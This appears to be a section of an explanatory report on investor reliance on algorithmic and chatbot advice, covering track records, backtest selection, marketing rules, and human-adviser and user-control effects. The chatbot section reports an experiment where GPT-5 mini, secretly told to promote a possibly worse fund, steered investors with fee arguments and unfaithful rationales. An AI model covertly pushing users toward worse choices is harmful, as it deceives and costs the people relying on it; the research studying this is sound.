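Ana could learn more from each forecast by recording how far it missed, but market movements would still hide most of the difference between her and the model. In the previous section's example, her estimate of a fund's average return is typically off by 8 points and the model's by 4. If the market typically adds an unpredictable shock of 20 points, her total error is √(20² + 8²) = 21.5 points and the model's is √(20² + 4²) = 20.4. The model's total error is only 5% smaller, even though its error in estimating the average return is half of hers. If all these errors are independent and normally distributed, she would need more than 350 years of annual forecasts to detect the difference by comparing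 squared errors, with the same 5% test and 80% power.

A firm can build a track record faster by forecasting many funds at once, but the gain is limited if the forecasts tend to be right or wrong together. If that correlation is 0.3 between any two of 100 funds, the 100 forecasts contain only as much information as 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3 independent ones, so Ana would still have to wait about ten years.

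### The best of many backtests

Firms that don't want to wait for a live track record can run a backtest, which applies a strategy to old data to see how it would have done. A backtest can cover decades in seconds, but an analyst can also run hundreds of them and show customers only the best.

Suppose all the strategies she tries are worthless, each right half the time in the long run. The next table shows roughly how often the luckiest one will have been right if the strategies are independent.

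| Strategies tried | Best result over one year of weekly forecasts | Best result over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 55% |
| 100 | 67% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 60% |

If the analyst had chosen one strategy in advance, 58% accuracy over five years would be strong evidence, since a coin would do that well less than 1% of the time. But if the analyst picked the best of 100 strategies that were no better than coin flips, a 58% result would be expected, and the chosen strategy would average 50% from then on. A customer who sees only the winning chart can't tell these cases apart, because the chart doesn't show how many strategies the analyst discarded.

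The simplest way to correct for this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, each strategy must pass a 0.05% test instead of a 5% test. The record needed to identify a model that is right 53% of the time then grows from 1,715 forecasts to about 4,700, or 91 years of weekly forecasts. This correction can be too strict because real strategies are often small variations on each other. But an outsider can't apply any correction without knowing how many attempts there were.

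This can happen without anyone cheating. An analyst who keeps adjusting a model until it fits the past has tried many strategies, even if she thinks of them as one. A firm that closes its unsuccessful portfolios and keeps advertising the others has made a similar selection from real results. Backtests of language models have another problem, because a model tested on forecasting 2024 prices may have been trained on text about them.

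### What firms may advertise

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Marketing Rule covers investment advisers registered with the commission, including robo-advisors. It defines hypothetical performance as results that none of the adviser's actual portfolios achieved, which includes backtests, model portfolios and projections. An adviser may advertise such results only if it has policies designed to ensure they are relevant to the likely financial situation and goals of the intended audience. It must also give that audience enough information to understand the criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations. When the commission adopted the rule in 2020, it said that advisers generally wouldn't be able to meet these conditions in advertisements aimed at a mass audience. Interactive tools that let a client simulate possible outcomes don't count as hypothetical performance, provided the adviser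 explains the method and its limits.

In the first case under the rule, in August 2023, the commission penalised Titan Global Capital Management, an adviser that served retail investors through an app, for advertising "annualized" results of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. The figure was based on only the strategy's first three weeks and assumed that the same performance would continue for a whole year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to roughly that figure over a year.

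In the European Union, a 2017 regulation under MiFID II requires investment firms that show clients a product's actual past performance to cover the last five years, or the product's whole life if that is shorter, in complete 12-month periods. Simulated past performance must be based on the real performance of the same or substantially the same investment or index, or of one that underlies it, and must carry a prominent warning. Firms may not base forecasts of future performance on simulated past performance.

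These rules prohibit some of the worst comparisons, but they don't make the remaining ones informative. With five years of weekly forecasts, a model that is right 53% of the time would pass the 5% significance test only about a quarter of the time. Neither set of rules expressly requires a firm to disclose how many strategies it tried before choosing one, and a warning that past performance is no guide to the future doesn't provide that number. The rules' general bans on misleading information could cover a flagrant case.

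### Track record or logic?

A good track record helps people decide how much to rely on a model in general better than an explanation of its logic does. Accuracy determines how much weight a model should get, and a record measures accuracy directly. The Osaka students gave the good and bad algorithms very different weights once they could compare the algorithms' errors with their own. In the demand experiment by Haubitz and colleagues, by contrast, two true descriptions of the logic led people to give identical forecasts very different weights. A record can also correct an overreaction to one failure. In the lemonade game, adoption fell after the adviser's single planned mistake, and a count of its earlier successes would have given players a direct reason to keep relying on it.

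People can judge a model by its track record only if the record is long, includes every forecast, was set down before the outcomes were known, and can be compared with a simple rule or the user's own results. Lenders can often meet these conditions. Distinguishing a credit model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 88% of the time takes about 1,550 independent decisions. A large lender may make that many in days, though it then has to wait to see who repays. A recession can still distort the comparison by making many borrowers default together.

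Unlike the explanations that exposed a false entry in the credit experiment, a track record can't show an applicant that the decision on her application is wrong, because even an excellent record gives only an average. A lender could make the record more relevant to her by reporting accuracy separately for groups such as self-employed applicants, but it would need enough cases in each group. The record helps people decide how much to trust the model before they see its answer. Once they see it, a checkable explanation can give them a reason to reject it.

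For a share fund, Ana will rarely have a track record worth relying on. Her app would help her most by showing every forecast it has published since launch, beside the results of predicting the fund's long-run average each time. If the firm has changed the model since then, she can learn less about the current version from the older forecasts. A new app might have only a few dozen forecasts to show, and however good they look, she should keep her own expectations close to the long-run average.

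## Do a chatbot's written reasons change what investors do?

Instead of opening her robo-advisor's app, Ana could ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to put more money into her fund. It would probably have no track record to show her, but it would give her a recommendation with several fluent paragraphs of reasons, and more if she asked. Experiments show that a chatbot's advice can greatly change investors' choices, for better or worse. Few experiments give people the same advice with and without reasons, so it is less clear how much of the change is due to the reasons.

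### A rationale is more generated text

A feature-importance chart shows a measurement of the model's behaviour, whereas a chatbot's rationale is more text that the language model generates word by word, as it does the recommendation. Reasons written after the recommendation can't have caused it, and although reasons written before it can influence it, so can things they don't mention.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to people. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws this distinction and summarises earlier tests. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that features added to a prompt could bias a model's written reasoning, so the answer did not always come from that reasoning. Madsen and colleagues (2024) found low faithfulness across the models they tested. *From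 Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives some reasons to expect low faithfulness. A model probably doesn't examine its own workings when it explains itself, a faithful account would require deciding and explaining to be separate, and the model may give whatever reasons suit the user. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't fit this kind of explanation, which makes the low scores harder to interpret.

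Other evidence suggests that the reasons carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which other models predicted how a language model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But a customer reading a single rationale can't tell whether it is one of the informative ones.

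Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, measured what drives a chatbot's investment advice. They invented 1,000 clients and had four of OpenAI's GPT models build each client a portfolio from 20 products and explain how the client's profile had led to it. They then fitted simpler statistical models that predicted the portfolios from the profiles, and used these to estimate how important each client characteristic was without looking inside the language models. In predicting how much to hold in shares, the client's stated risk tolerance made up 88% of the total importance for GPT-4o and 55% for the newer GPT-5.4. Income mattered very little in most of the models' recommendations.

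Ross and Lo didn't compare the written rationales with these figures, so their study doesn't show how many rationales were unfaithful, but it does show how one could mislead. Suppose a chatbot tells Ana that it chose 80% in shares because of her age, her salary, her small mortgage and her appetite for risk. All four facts may be true and relevant even if only the last one affected the number. She couldn't tell this from the rationale. She would have to ask the same question many times, changing only her age or salary, which is roughly what Ross and Lo did.

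### Two funds that track the same index

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides the clearest test of how far a chatbot can steer investors. Of the 3,700 participants in its online experiment, 2,300 acted as investors and the rest played advisers or a bank.

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods. They decided once how much to put into an index fund every period, from 15 to 100 units, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the imaginary index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. The investor then chose between two providers whose funds tracked this index. Provider A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

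For any given payment, one provider was better whatever the index did. An investor who pays in x units keeps (x − 2) × 0.91 of the fund's growth with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B. The two are equal at x = 4 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 66.7, so A is better for payments of 66 or less and B for payments of 67 or more. For a payment of 100, A gives 89.2 and B gives 91.2. The right answer therefore doesn't depend on luck or on how much risk a person likes, two of the problems that make reliance so hard to score in finance.

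Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Others first talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and could send it up to ten messages. Greubel and colleagues instructed the chatbot to promote a randomly chosen provider but gave it no arguments to use, and they didn't tell investors about the instruction. Other investors got advice from a human participant who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose a particular provider. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund.

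| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. If the chatbot never pushed anyone away from the fund it promoted, then 65% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund switched to the better one (23.5 ÷ 36.3), and 46% of those who would have chosen the better fund switched to the worse one (29.3 ÷ 63.7). This rough estimate suggests that investors resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice.

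A chatbot like this one helps investors on average only if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time. If it promoted each fund half the time, about 61% of investors would choose correctly, slightly fewer than with no advice.

Investors who had chosen to pay in 67 units or more were correct 87.7% of the time without advice, but only 48.4% of the time when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. They were on average more financially literate than the others, so some knowledge of finance didn't protect them. They may have done well without advice partly because they habitually picked the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them, and it is probably easier to argue someone out of a habit than out of a calculation.

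The model's rationale was also clearly unfaithful. Before the experiment, Greubel and colleagues asked the model 1,000 times simply to identify the better provider, and it was right 99% of the time. When it recommended the worse one during the experiment, it did so because of the hidden instruction, yet its messages nearly always discussed fees. It could do this without lying, for example by telling an investor paying in 100 units that A's commission was only a third of B's.

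The main reason for caution is that, under the game's rules, choosing the worse fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average, and sometimes nothing, depending on how much she paid in. Someone with so little at stake may sensibly trust a chatbot instead of doing the arithmetic. A real saver has far more reason to check, because a small difference in annual fees compounds over decades, but she also faces more complicated products.

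### Telling investors that the bank has an interest

When the chatbot was presented as the bank's, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. Greubel and colleagues told some investors that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. They expected this to make people more sceptical, but it made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose correctly with the disclosure and 34.4% without it.

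The standard error of that difference is 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +9. Disclosure could have undone as much as a third of the 29-point harm and the effect would still not have been statistically detectable. The researchers also ran the versions on different days instead of assigning people to them at random, though adjusting for differences between the groups changed the result little.

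The disclosure was also vague, so investors didn't learn how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. A wary investor could have guessed that the bank earned money from whatever its chatbot recommended, but a specific notice, such as "the bank earns £2.50 if you pick Provider A", might have worked better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which explicitly labelling products as sponsored didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's success in selling them.

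An investor who reads even a perfectly clear disclosure learns that the advice may be biased, but not whether it is wrong. A biased chatbot was right half the time in this experiment, so an investor who ignored it would lose good advice as well as bad. She would do better to check the chatbot's reasons against the fees, but the disclosure doesn't make that any easier.

In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg concluded that transparency about AI use is not enough and that providers should have to align advice with customers' interests. The paper proposes that if two available products offer the same benefits and one always pays less after fees, a firm shouldn't recommend the worse one unless it can document something about the client that reverses the ranking. Existing law partly covers this. The EU's MiFID II bars firms from paying staff to recommend one product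 when another would suit the client better, and Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a similar rule covers programming an AI system to favour a product. In the United States, brokers can't meet their duty to act in a retail customer's best interest through disclosure alone.

A screen of this kind would catch only the easy cases, such as a choice between two funds that track the same index. In most of the choices Ana faces, the options carry different risks and neither is better in every possible future.

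### Was it the reasons?

Greubel and colleagues had no group that saw the chatbot's recommendation without its arguments, so they can't say how many investors would have followed a bare "choose Provider A". They did examine the transcripts for reasons why the chatbot was more successful than the human advisers. The chatbot and the humans made clear recommendations about equally often, and investors sent them similar numbers of messages. The chatbot referred to fees in 91% of conversations and the humans in 81%, but differences in the type of argument didn't explain the chatbot's greater success.

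They then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, from 1 to 9, without saying who had given the advice. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.2 and the humans' 4.7. Once the researchers allowed for these ratings, the chatbot's 12-point advantage in getting people to choose the promoted fund shrank to 2 points, although it was 6 points when they also allowed for features of the language such as tone. This suggests that the quality of the argument mattered. GPT-5 mini was rating its own advice in 60% of the conversations, but a second model, from another company, gave similar results. Neither model's ratings resolve the other problem, which is that "persuasive" may mean little more than "effective".

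Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of a chatbot's explanations outside finance. They asked 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The researchers got the explanations from ChatGPT, which gave reasons for both the right and the wrong answer when asked why each was correct.

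| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, so only the sources clearly helped people rely on Theta when they should.

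The sources worked because they let people check the answers, much as some explanations helped people catch false entries in credit decisions. They were real pages and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict a wrong answer. But participants clicked on a source in only 22 to 28% of the cases where they could. Some seem to have treated the mere presence of links as a sign of quality, which would be a poor guide if the links were bad.

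Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, then put the country's population at about 213 million out of 430 million. People relied less on these wrong answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. The loan reviewers responded similarly when an algorithm's output conflicted with itself. But the contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

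These results don't apply directly to investing. Investors can follow a link to check a fund's fees or last year's earnings, but not whether the fund will return 10% next year. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, a short written rationale made no detectable difference to how far Korean savers followed a recommended portfolio. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had no idea of the answer and nothing else to base one on. A reason probably matters most to people in that position, including some investors.

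### One-sided analyses and friendly advisers

Professional investors also changed their minds after reading AI-generated arguments. In *Beyond Turing Test* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2024), five financial experts and eight finance students read a neutral summary of a company's earnings call, in which managers discuss results with analysts. The participants predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next three days. They then read a one-sided analysis of the same call, written by either a professional analyst or GPT-4, and could change their prediction. The researchers had told GPT-4 which side to take.

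After reading GPT-4's analyses, the students changed their predictions 31% of the time and the experts 25%. The three experts with more than ten years' experience did so only 16% of the time. After reading the professional analysts' reports, students changed their predictions 25% of the time and experts 28%. Students also rated GPT-4's ordinary analyses as more convincing than the analysts' reports (4.1 against 3.2 out of 5), while the experts preferred the analysts' reports (3.5 against 2.8). Experience seems to have made people less easily impressed by GPT-4's writing.

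However, it didn't make the experts' final predictions any better. Accuracy fell from 61% to 46% among students and from 61% to 45% among experts after they read the one-sided documents. But the experiment used only 75 calls, and the researchers deliberately chose texts that had made a forecasting program change its prediction. Such texts will be unusually good at changing minds, and changing predictions that are better than chance will tend to make them worse. The figures therefore don't show how much harm an ordinary generated analysis would do.

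A later study by some of the same researchers looked at conversation instead of one-sided documents. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people from a university to play investors with set preferences, such as a cautious investor who wants regular dividends. A chatbot built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked each participant about these preferences and then discussed four shares with them, one at a time. Participants ranked the shares, and the researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

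The average correlation was 0.11 with a chatbot that ignored the participant's preferences and 0.31 with one that used them. For the second chatbot, it was 0.48 when the chatbot had identified most of the preferences correctly and −0.23 when it hadn't, meaning participants then tended to rank the shares the wrong way round. Yet participants rated the two chatbots nearly the same, and trust in competence was 5.69 out of 7 for both. They couldn't tell from a chatbot's confident discussion of a share whether it was based on the right preferences.

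Part of the gap between 0.48 and −0.23 may come from the participants. Some confused basic terms such as growth and value shares, and people who confuse these will probably misinform the chatbot and also rank the shares badly.

Takayanagi and colleagues also compared a chatbot prompted to sound extroverted with one prompted to sound conscientious. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted one (5.46 against 4.89), although their rankings were worse with it (correlations of 0.12 against 0.26). The researchers describe this as a preference for worse advice. The preference is statistically significant, but the difference in ranking quality probably isn't. For random rankings of four shares, correlations have a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.58. With about 30 conversations for each chatbot, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, slightly more than the observed difference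 of 0.14. A safer conclusion is that personality affected how much people liked the adviser without making their choices detectably better.

### The same advice in different words

The style of written reasons can change how people judge them, even when the substance stays the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, wrote advice for eight financial decisions in three styles: an AI assistant's, a certified financial planner's and an online community's. For each decision, the recommendation, figures and core reasoning were the same in all three styles. The 285 American participants saw the advice with a correct source label, a wrong one or none.

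The style affected how people judged the message and its safety more than the label did. Labelling the advice as an expert's mainly made its source seem more knowledgeable. People liked the planner's style best even when they saw no labels. A language model can easily imitate that style, so the style is weak evidence that anyone qualified has reviewed the advice. Participants only said whether they would feel comfortable following the advice, and they had no money at stake.

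Plainer language can also make people more willing to invest. *How AI-generated plain English changes investor interest in mutual funds* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Gong and Müller of the Technical University of Munich, who used a language model to write short summaries of real fund documents. In the main experiment, 314 people each read summaries of two different funds, one in everyday language and one that kept the professional terms. Both types had the same length and structure. People rated the plain versions about 11% higher for accessibility and were 10% more likely to say they would invest. The effect was similar whether people knew a lot or a little about finance.

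The plain summaries described the same sorts of funds as the technical ones, so the extra interest didn't come from better products. Plain English would help people who had avoided decent funds because they couldn't follow the documents. But if a fund is expensive or too risky for them, a clear summary ought to make them less willing to buy it. To test this, a study would have to measure the effect of plain language separately for good and bad funds, instead of averaging over all of them.

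### Evidence that chatbots help

Many people invest badly without advice, so following a chatbot could still leave them better off. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked a representative sample of people to write their own requests for advice, gave those requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the effects of following its answers over a lifetime. More people would hold diversified share funds, and people would hold fewer shares as they aged and keep larger emergency savings. These choices are broadly in line with standard economic theory. But the simulation assumes that people follow the advice, while the other experiments were designed to measure whether they do.

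Generated text can also improve people's own forecasts. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes a 2024 paper by Kim, Kim and colleagues that compared AI summaries of earnings calls with the raw transcripts. Summaries matched to the reader's level improved the accuracy of earnings forecasts by 18% for sophisticated investors and 7% for others. This result may differ so much from that of the one-sided analyses because the summaries were meant to inform readers rather than persuade them.

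If investors do better after adopting an AI assistant, that alone doesn't show that its reasons helped them, because they also got its recommendations and its answers to their questions. An investor may move into an index fund because a paragraph on fees convinced her, or because the assistant named a fund and spared her the search. In the second case, a one-line recommendation might have worked just as well. To find out whether the reasons matter, a firm would have to give some users recommendations with reasons and others the same recommendations without them.

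Access to a chatbot doesn't always help. *Money Talks*, an FCA research note (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), tested guidance on choosing a savings account. People who had only a chatbot chose the right account less often than people who had an ordinary page of questions and answers, even when they used the chatbot a lot. The chatbot was very limited and users had to pick from preset questions, so the result is mainly a warning about design.

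Users can ask a real chatbot for reasons to do what they already want to do. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots can encourage people to invest in the stock market by making it easier to start, but that users can also prompt an unbiased chatbot to confirm beliefs they want to hold. Suppose Ana already wants to buy a single technology share. She can ask for the case for buying it, get five good paragraphs, and feel that she has done her research. Her request makes the answer one-sided, even if no bank has given the chatbot a hidden instruction.

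### What investors believe about chatbots

Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 Opinium poll of 836 UK retail investors, in which 54% had used AI to get investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

The FCA surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking about it. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* (2026) reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the traditional press and 29% for social media influencers. Most accepted that AI can give inaccurate information (73%) and understood that they should check the sources it refers to (86%), yet 38% were happy to make an investment decision based on AI's output alone. If all these figures cover the same people, at least 11% accepted that AI can be wrong but were still happy to rely on it alone.

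Young investors who say that one should check sources probably don't always do so. Kim and colleagues' participants rarely clicked on sources, and although the two groups differ, it would be surprising if young investors checked them three times as often as those participants did.

Their beliefs about the law were less accurate. In the survey, 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they would get compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service if acting on AI's advice went badly. The FCA says that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice probably would be. The two can look identical on a phone. If Ana moves her savings because her bank's advice tool gave unsuitable reasons, she may have somewhere to complain, but she will probably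 have to bear the loss herself if a general-purpose chatbot gave her the same reasons.

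## Do a human adviser or more control matter more than an explanation?

A firm can get more customers to follow its model without explaining it, by putting a human adviser's name on the recommendation or letting customers adjust it. In experiments, letting people make even tiny adjustments often raised reliance by 20 percentage points or more, and involving a human adviser raised it by roughly 5 to 15. Neither change reliably helped people tell good advice from bad. People gained mainly when the advice was better than their own judgment.

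### A banker's name on the advice

Yang and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network to predict defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. Twenty-seven bankers judged past loans, saw the network's risk ratings and then made final recommendations.

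In autumn 2021, research assistants approached customers in two branches, and the analysis included 130 of them. For each of ten past loans, customers chose whether to invest €100 or keep it, first on their own and again after seeing advice. At least one in ten participants would be paid according to one of their decisions, picked at random. One group got the AI's advice, another got advice from a bank manager who had worked with the AI, and a third got the manager's advice without any mention of AI.

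On the four loans for which the AI and the banker gave the same advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% when it came from the banker and the AI. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 25. The gap was 21 points for loans that the adviser rated riskier and 9 points for the rest. If those two estimates are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a banker matters more for risky investments, though that is plausible.

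Customers could not use the banker's involvement to judge accuracy, because the AI and the banker were each right about seven of the ten loans. Across the larger set of loans that the bankers had judged, their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases, with no detectable effect on accuracy (3 points lower, p = 0.23).

However, customers read that the banker could make the assessment more accurate by combining expertise with the AI's information, and that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them. The description of the AI alone included neither claim, so these claims may account for part of the effect.

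A follow-up experiment online removed most of these differences. All 87 participants in the analysis saw identical advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. They followed it in 71% of cases when it came from a banker using AI and 65% when it came from AI alone. After adjustments, the gap was 7 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 13). This is probably a better estimate of the effect of a banker's involvement alone, though it is statistically compatible with the earlier result.

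Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, or how comfortable people feel about relying on the adviser, especially when they are unsure of their own decisions. Participants had expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time, so they don't seem to have followed the banker because they thought bankers were especially accurate. But they rated their emotional trust after making their decisions, so some may have felt more comfortable with an adviser because they had already followed the advice.

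### Were the bank's customers better off?

Yang and colleagues report that customers who got the banker's advice earned 45% more than those who got the AI's. The researchers compared the logarithm of each payoff plus one, so the figure doesn't mean 45% more euros. This scale gives total losses a lot of weight. A customer who turned down a loan kept €100, which scores 4.6, while one who invested in a loan that defaulted scored 0. Avoiding one default therefore counts as much as doubling €100 almost seven times.

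The loan terms and outcomes the researchers list give a better idea of the money at stake. A customer who followed all of the banker's recommendations would have ended up with about €111 per loan on average, compared with €107 for someone who followed all of the AI's. A customer who ignored both and invested in every loan would have got €112, because high interest on the repaid loans made up for three defaults.

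Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115 before the advice to €111 after it, so the results don't show that following the advice more closely earned customers more. But ten loans are too few to show that the advice was bad, and a cautious customer might accept a lower return to avoid total losses.

A banker's involvement can improve decisions overall if the advice is usually right. If it makes people follow both right and wrong advice 15.5 percentage points more often, and the advice is right 70% of the time, they make the correct decision 15.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) ≈ 6 points more often. If the advice were right only 30% of the time, they would make the correct decision about 6 points less often. Yang and colleagues didn't report separately how often customers followed right and wrong recommendations, so their study measures uptake but can't show whether reliance became better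 calibrated.

If Ana's app labels a forecast "reviewed by our investment team", she should want to know how often the team changes forecasts and whether those changes make them more accurate.

### The right to change a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested a remedy for the aversion they had named a year earlier. Participants predicted American school students' percentile ranks in a maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

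In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
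| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People seem to have wanted some control but cared little about how much they got. Those who could adjust forecasts by 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average. The effect also applies to human forecasts. In another experiment by the same team, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who used a model's from 46% to 69%.

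The result also holds for share prices, at least in a small laboratory test. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 German students forecast the price of an artificial share in ten periods. The price depended on four known factors and chance. Before starting, each student chose whether to be paid for her own forecasts or for those of a "forecasting computer" that made the best use of the same information. Among students who couldn't influence the computer's forecasts, 44% chose it, compared with 69% of those who could adjust the forecasts by up to €5.

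A third group could choose how much weight the computer gave to market sentiment, and 58% of them used the computer. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that control over the output works better than control over the input. But with about 52 students in each group, the 11-point difference between the two kinds of control has a standard error of about 9 points. The experiment supports letting people adjust a forecast, but it doesn't show which kind of control is better.

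### What people do with the control

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same school-test task to examine what happens after people accept the model. The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. The two sets were almost identical, and participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could edit it freely.

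Letting participants edit the recommendations raised the share of choices in favour of the algorithm from 66% to 73%, but also raised the average error of the final predictions from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04). The increase in error is small. It is more worrying that participants edited the least accurate quarter of recommendations less often than the more accurate ones (60% against 64%), and made smaller changes when they did.

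That is the opposite of calibrated reliance, though participants weren't necessarily careless. They saw the same nine facts about each student that the algorithm used. When a student with an ordinary profile did extraordinarily well, neither they nor the algorithm could have predicted it from those facts. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn which of their edits helped.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that control improved accuracy, while Sele and Chugunova found that it reduced it. The results differ largely because of what people used when they rejected the model. In the first study, they used their own forecasts, which were much worse, so using the model more often improved accuracy. In the second, they used a human recommendation that was just as good as the model, so using the model more often did not make up for the accuracy lost through their edits.

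Letting people edit a model's forecasts can lead more of them to use it, but free editing can add enough error to roughly cancel the benefit. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people missed by 24.5 percentiles on average when they relied on themselves, 18.2 when they used the model unchanged, 20.3 when they could edit its forecasts freely, and 17.9 when they could change them by at most 10 percentiles. Suppose that 47% of people use the model when they can't edit it and 70% when they can, about the rates in the second experiment, and that everyone else misses by 24.5. The average error would then be about 21.5 percentiles without editing, 21.6 with free editing, and 19.9 with limited editing.

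| Right to edit | Share using the model | Average error of everyone's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 70% | 0.70 × 17.9 + 0.30 × 24.5 ≈ 19.9 |
| Unlimited | 70% | 0.70 × 20.3 + 0.30 × 24.5 ≈ 21.6 |

On these figures, unlimited editing cancels the whole benefit of getting more people to use the model, while limited editing preserves it. The calculation gives only a rough idea of the trade-off, because it combines results from different experiments and people in the third chose their own methods.

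Limiting how far users can change a model's output makes sense only if they know little that the model doesn't. The suppliers studied by Costello and colleagues benefited from adjusting their customers' credit limits, and allowing them only token adjustments could have removed much of that benefit. Ana may know things about her own finances that justify a large change to her recommended portfolio, but she rarely knows anything comparable about the fund's future return.

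Firms can also use a token right to adjust forecasts as a sales technique. Suppose a firm's model always overstates returns by 5 points, and the app lets customers move each forecast by 1 point. More customers may then use the forecasts and be satisfied with them, even though they can't correct the error. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had been able to edit the model thought more highly of its accuracy relative to their own. That was justified because the model was more accurate than they were, but the same effect could lead people to keep relying on a poor model.

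### Asking for the user's own estimate first

Another option is to have people commit to their own estimate before they see the model's. This gives them something to compare the advice with and should weaken anchoring on the model's number. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the order in two experiments outside finance. Participants judged defendants in mock criminal cases and got support from a supposed AI either before or after giving their own judgment. Incorrect support swayed them more when they saw it first.

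The bank customers in the German experiment and the online participants all decided about each loan before seeing any advice. Both groups still followed advice more when it came from a banker and an AI together. People can therefore be influenced by a cue that gives no information about accuracy, even after making an initial decision. Because everyone decided first, neither experiment can show whether the cue would have had a larger effect without that step.

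Weakening the anchor isn't always desirable. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants saw the model's forecasts before entering their own and could use them as they liked. Their forecasts were within 8 percentiles of the model's on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts. Staying close to the model protected them from very large errors because it forecast better than they did, but staying as close to a worse model would have harmed them.

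Asking people for their own estimate first is most useful when that estimate contains independent information, as a loan reviewer's may. Ana's first guess about a share fund may be little more than last year's return. Requiring her to wait a day before accepting a recommendation would give her time to check the fees or correct an outdated salary, but it also wouldn't help her judge whether the forecast was right.

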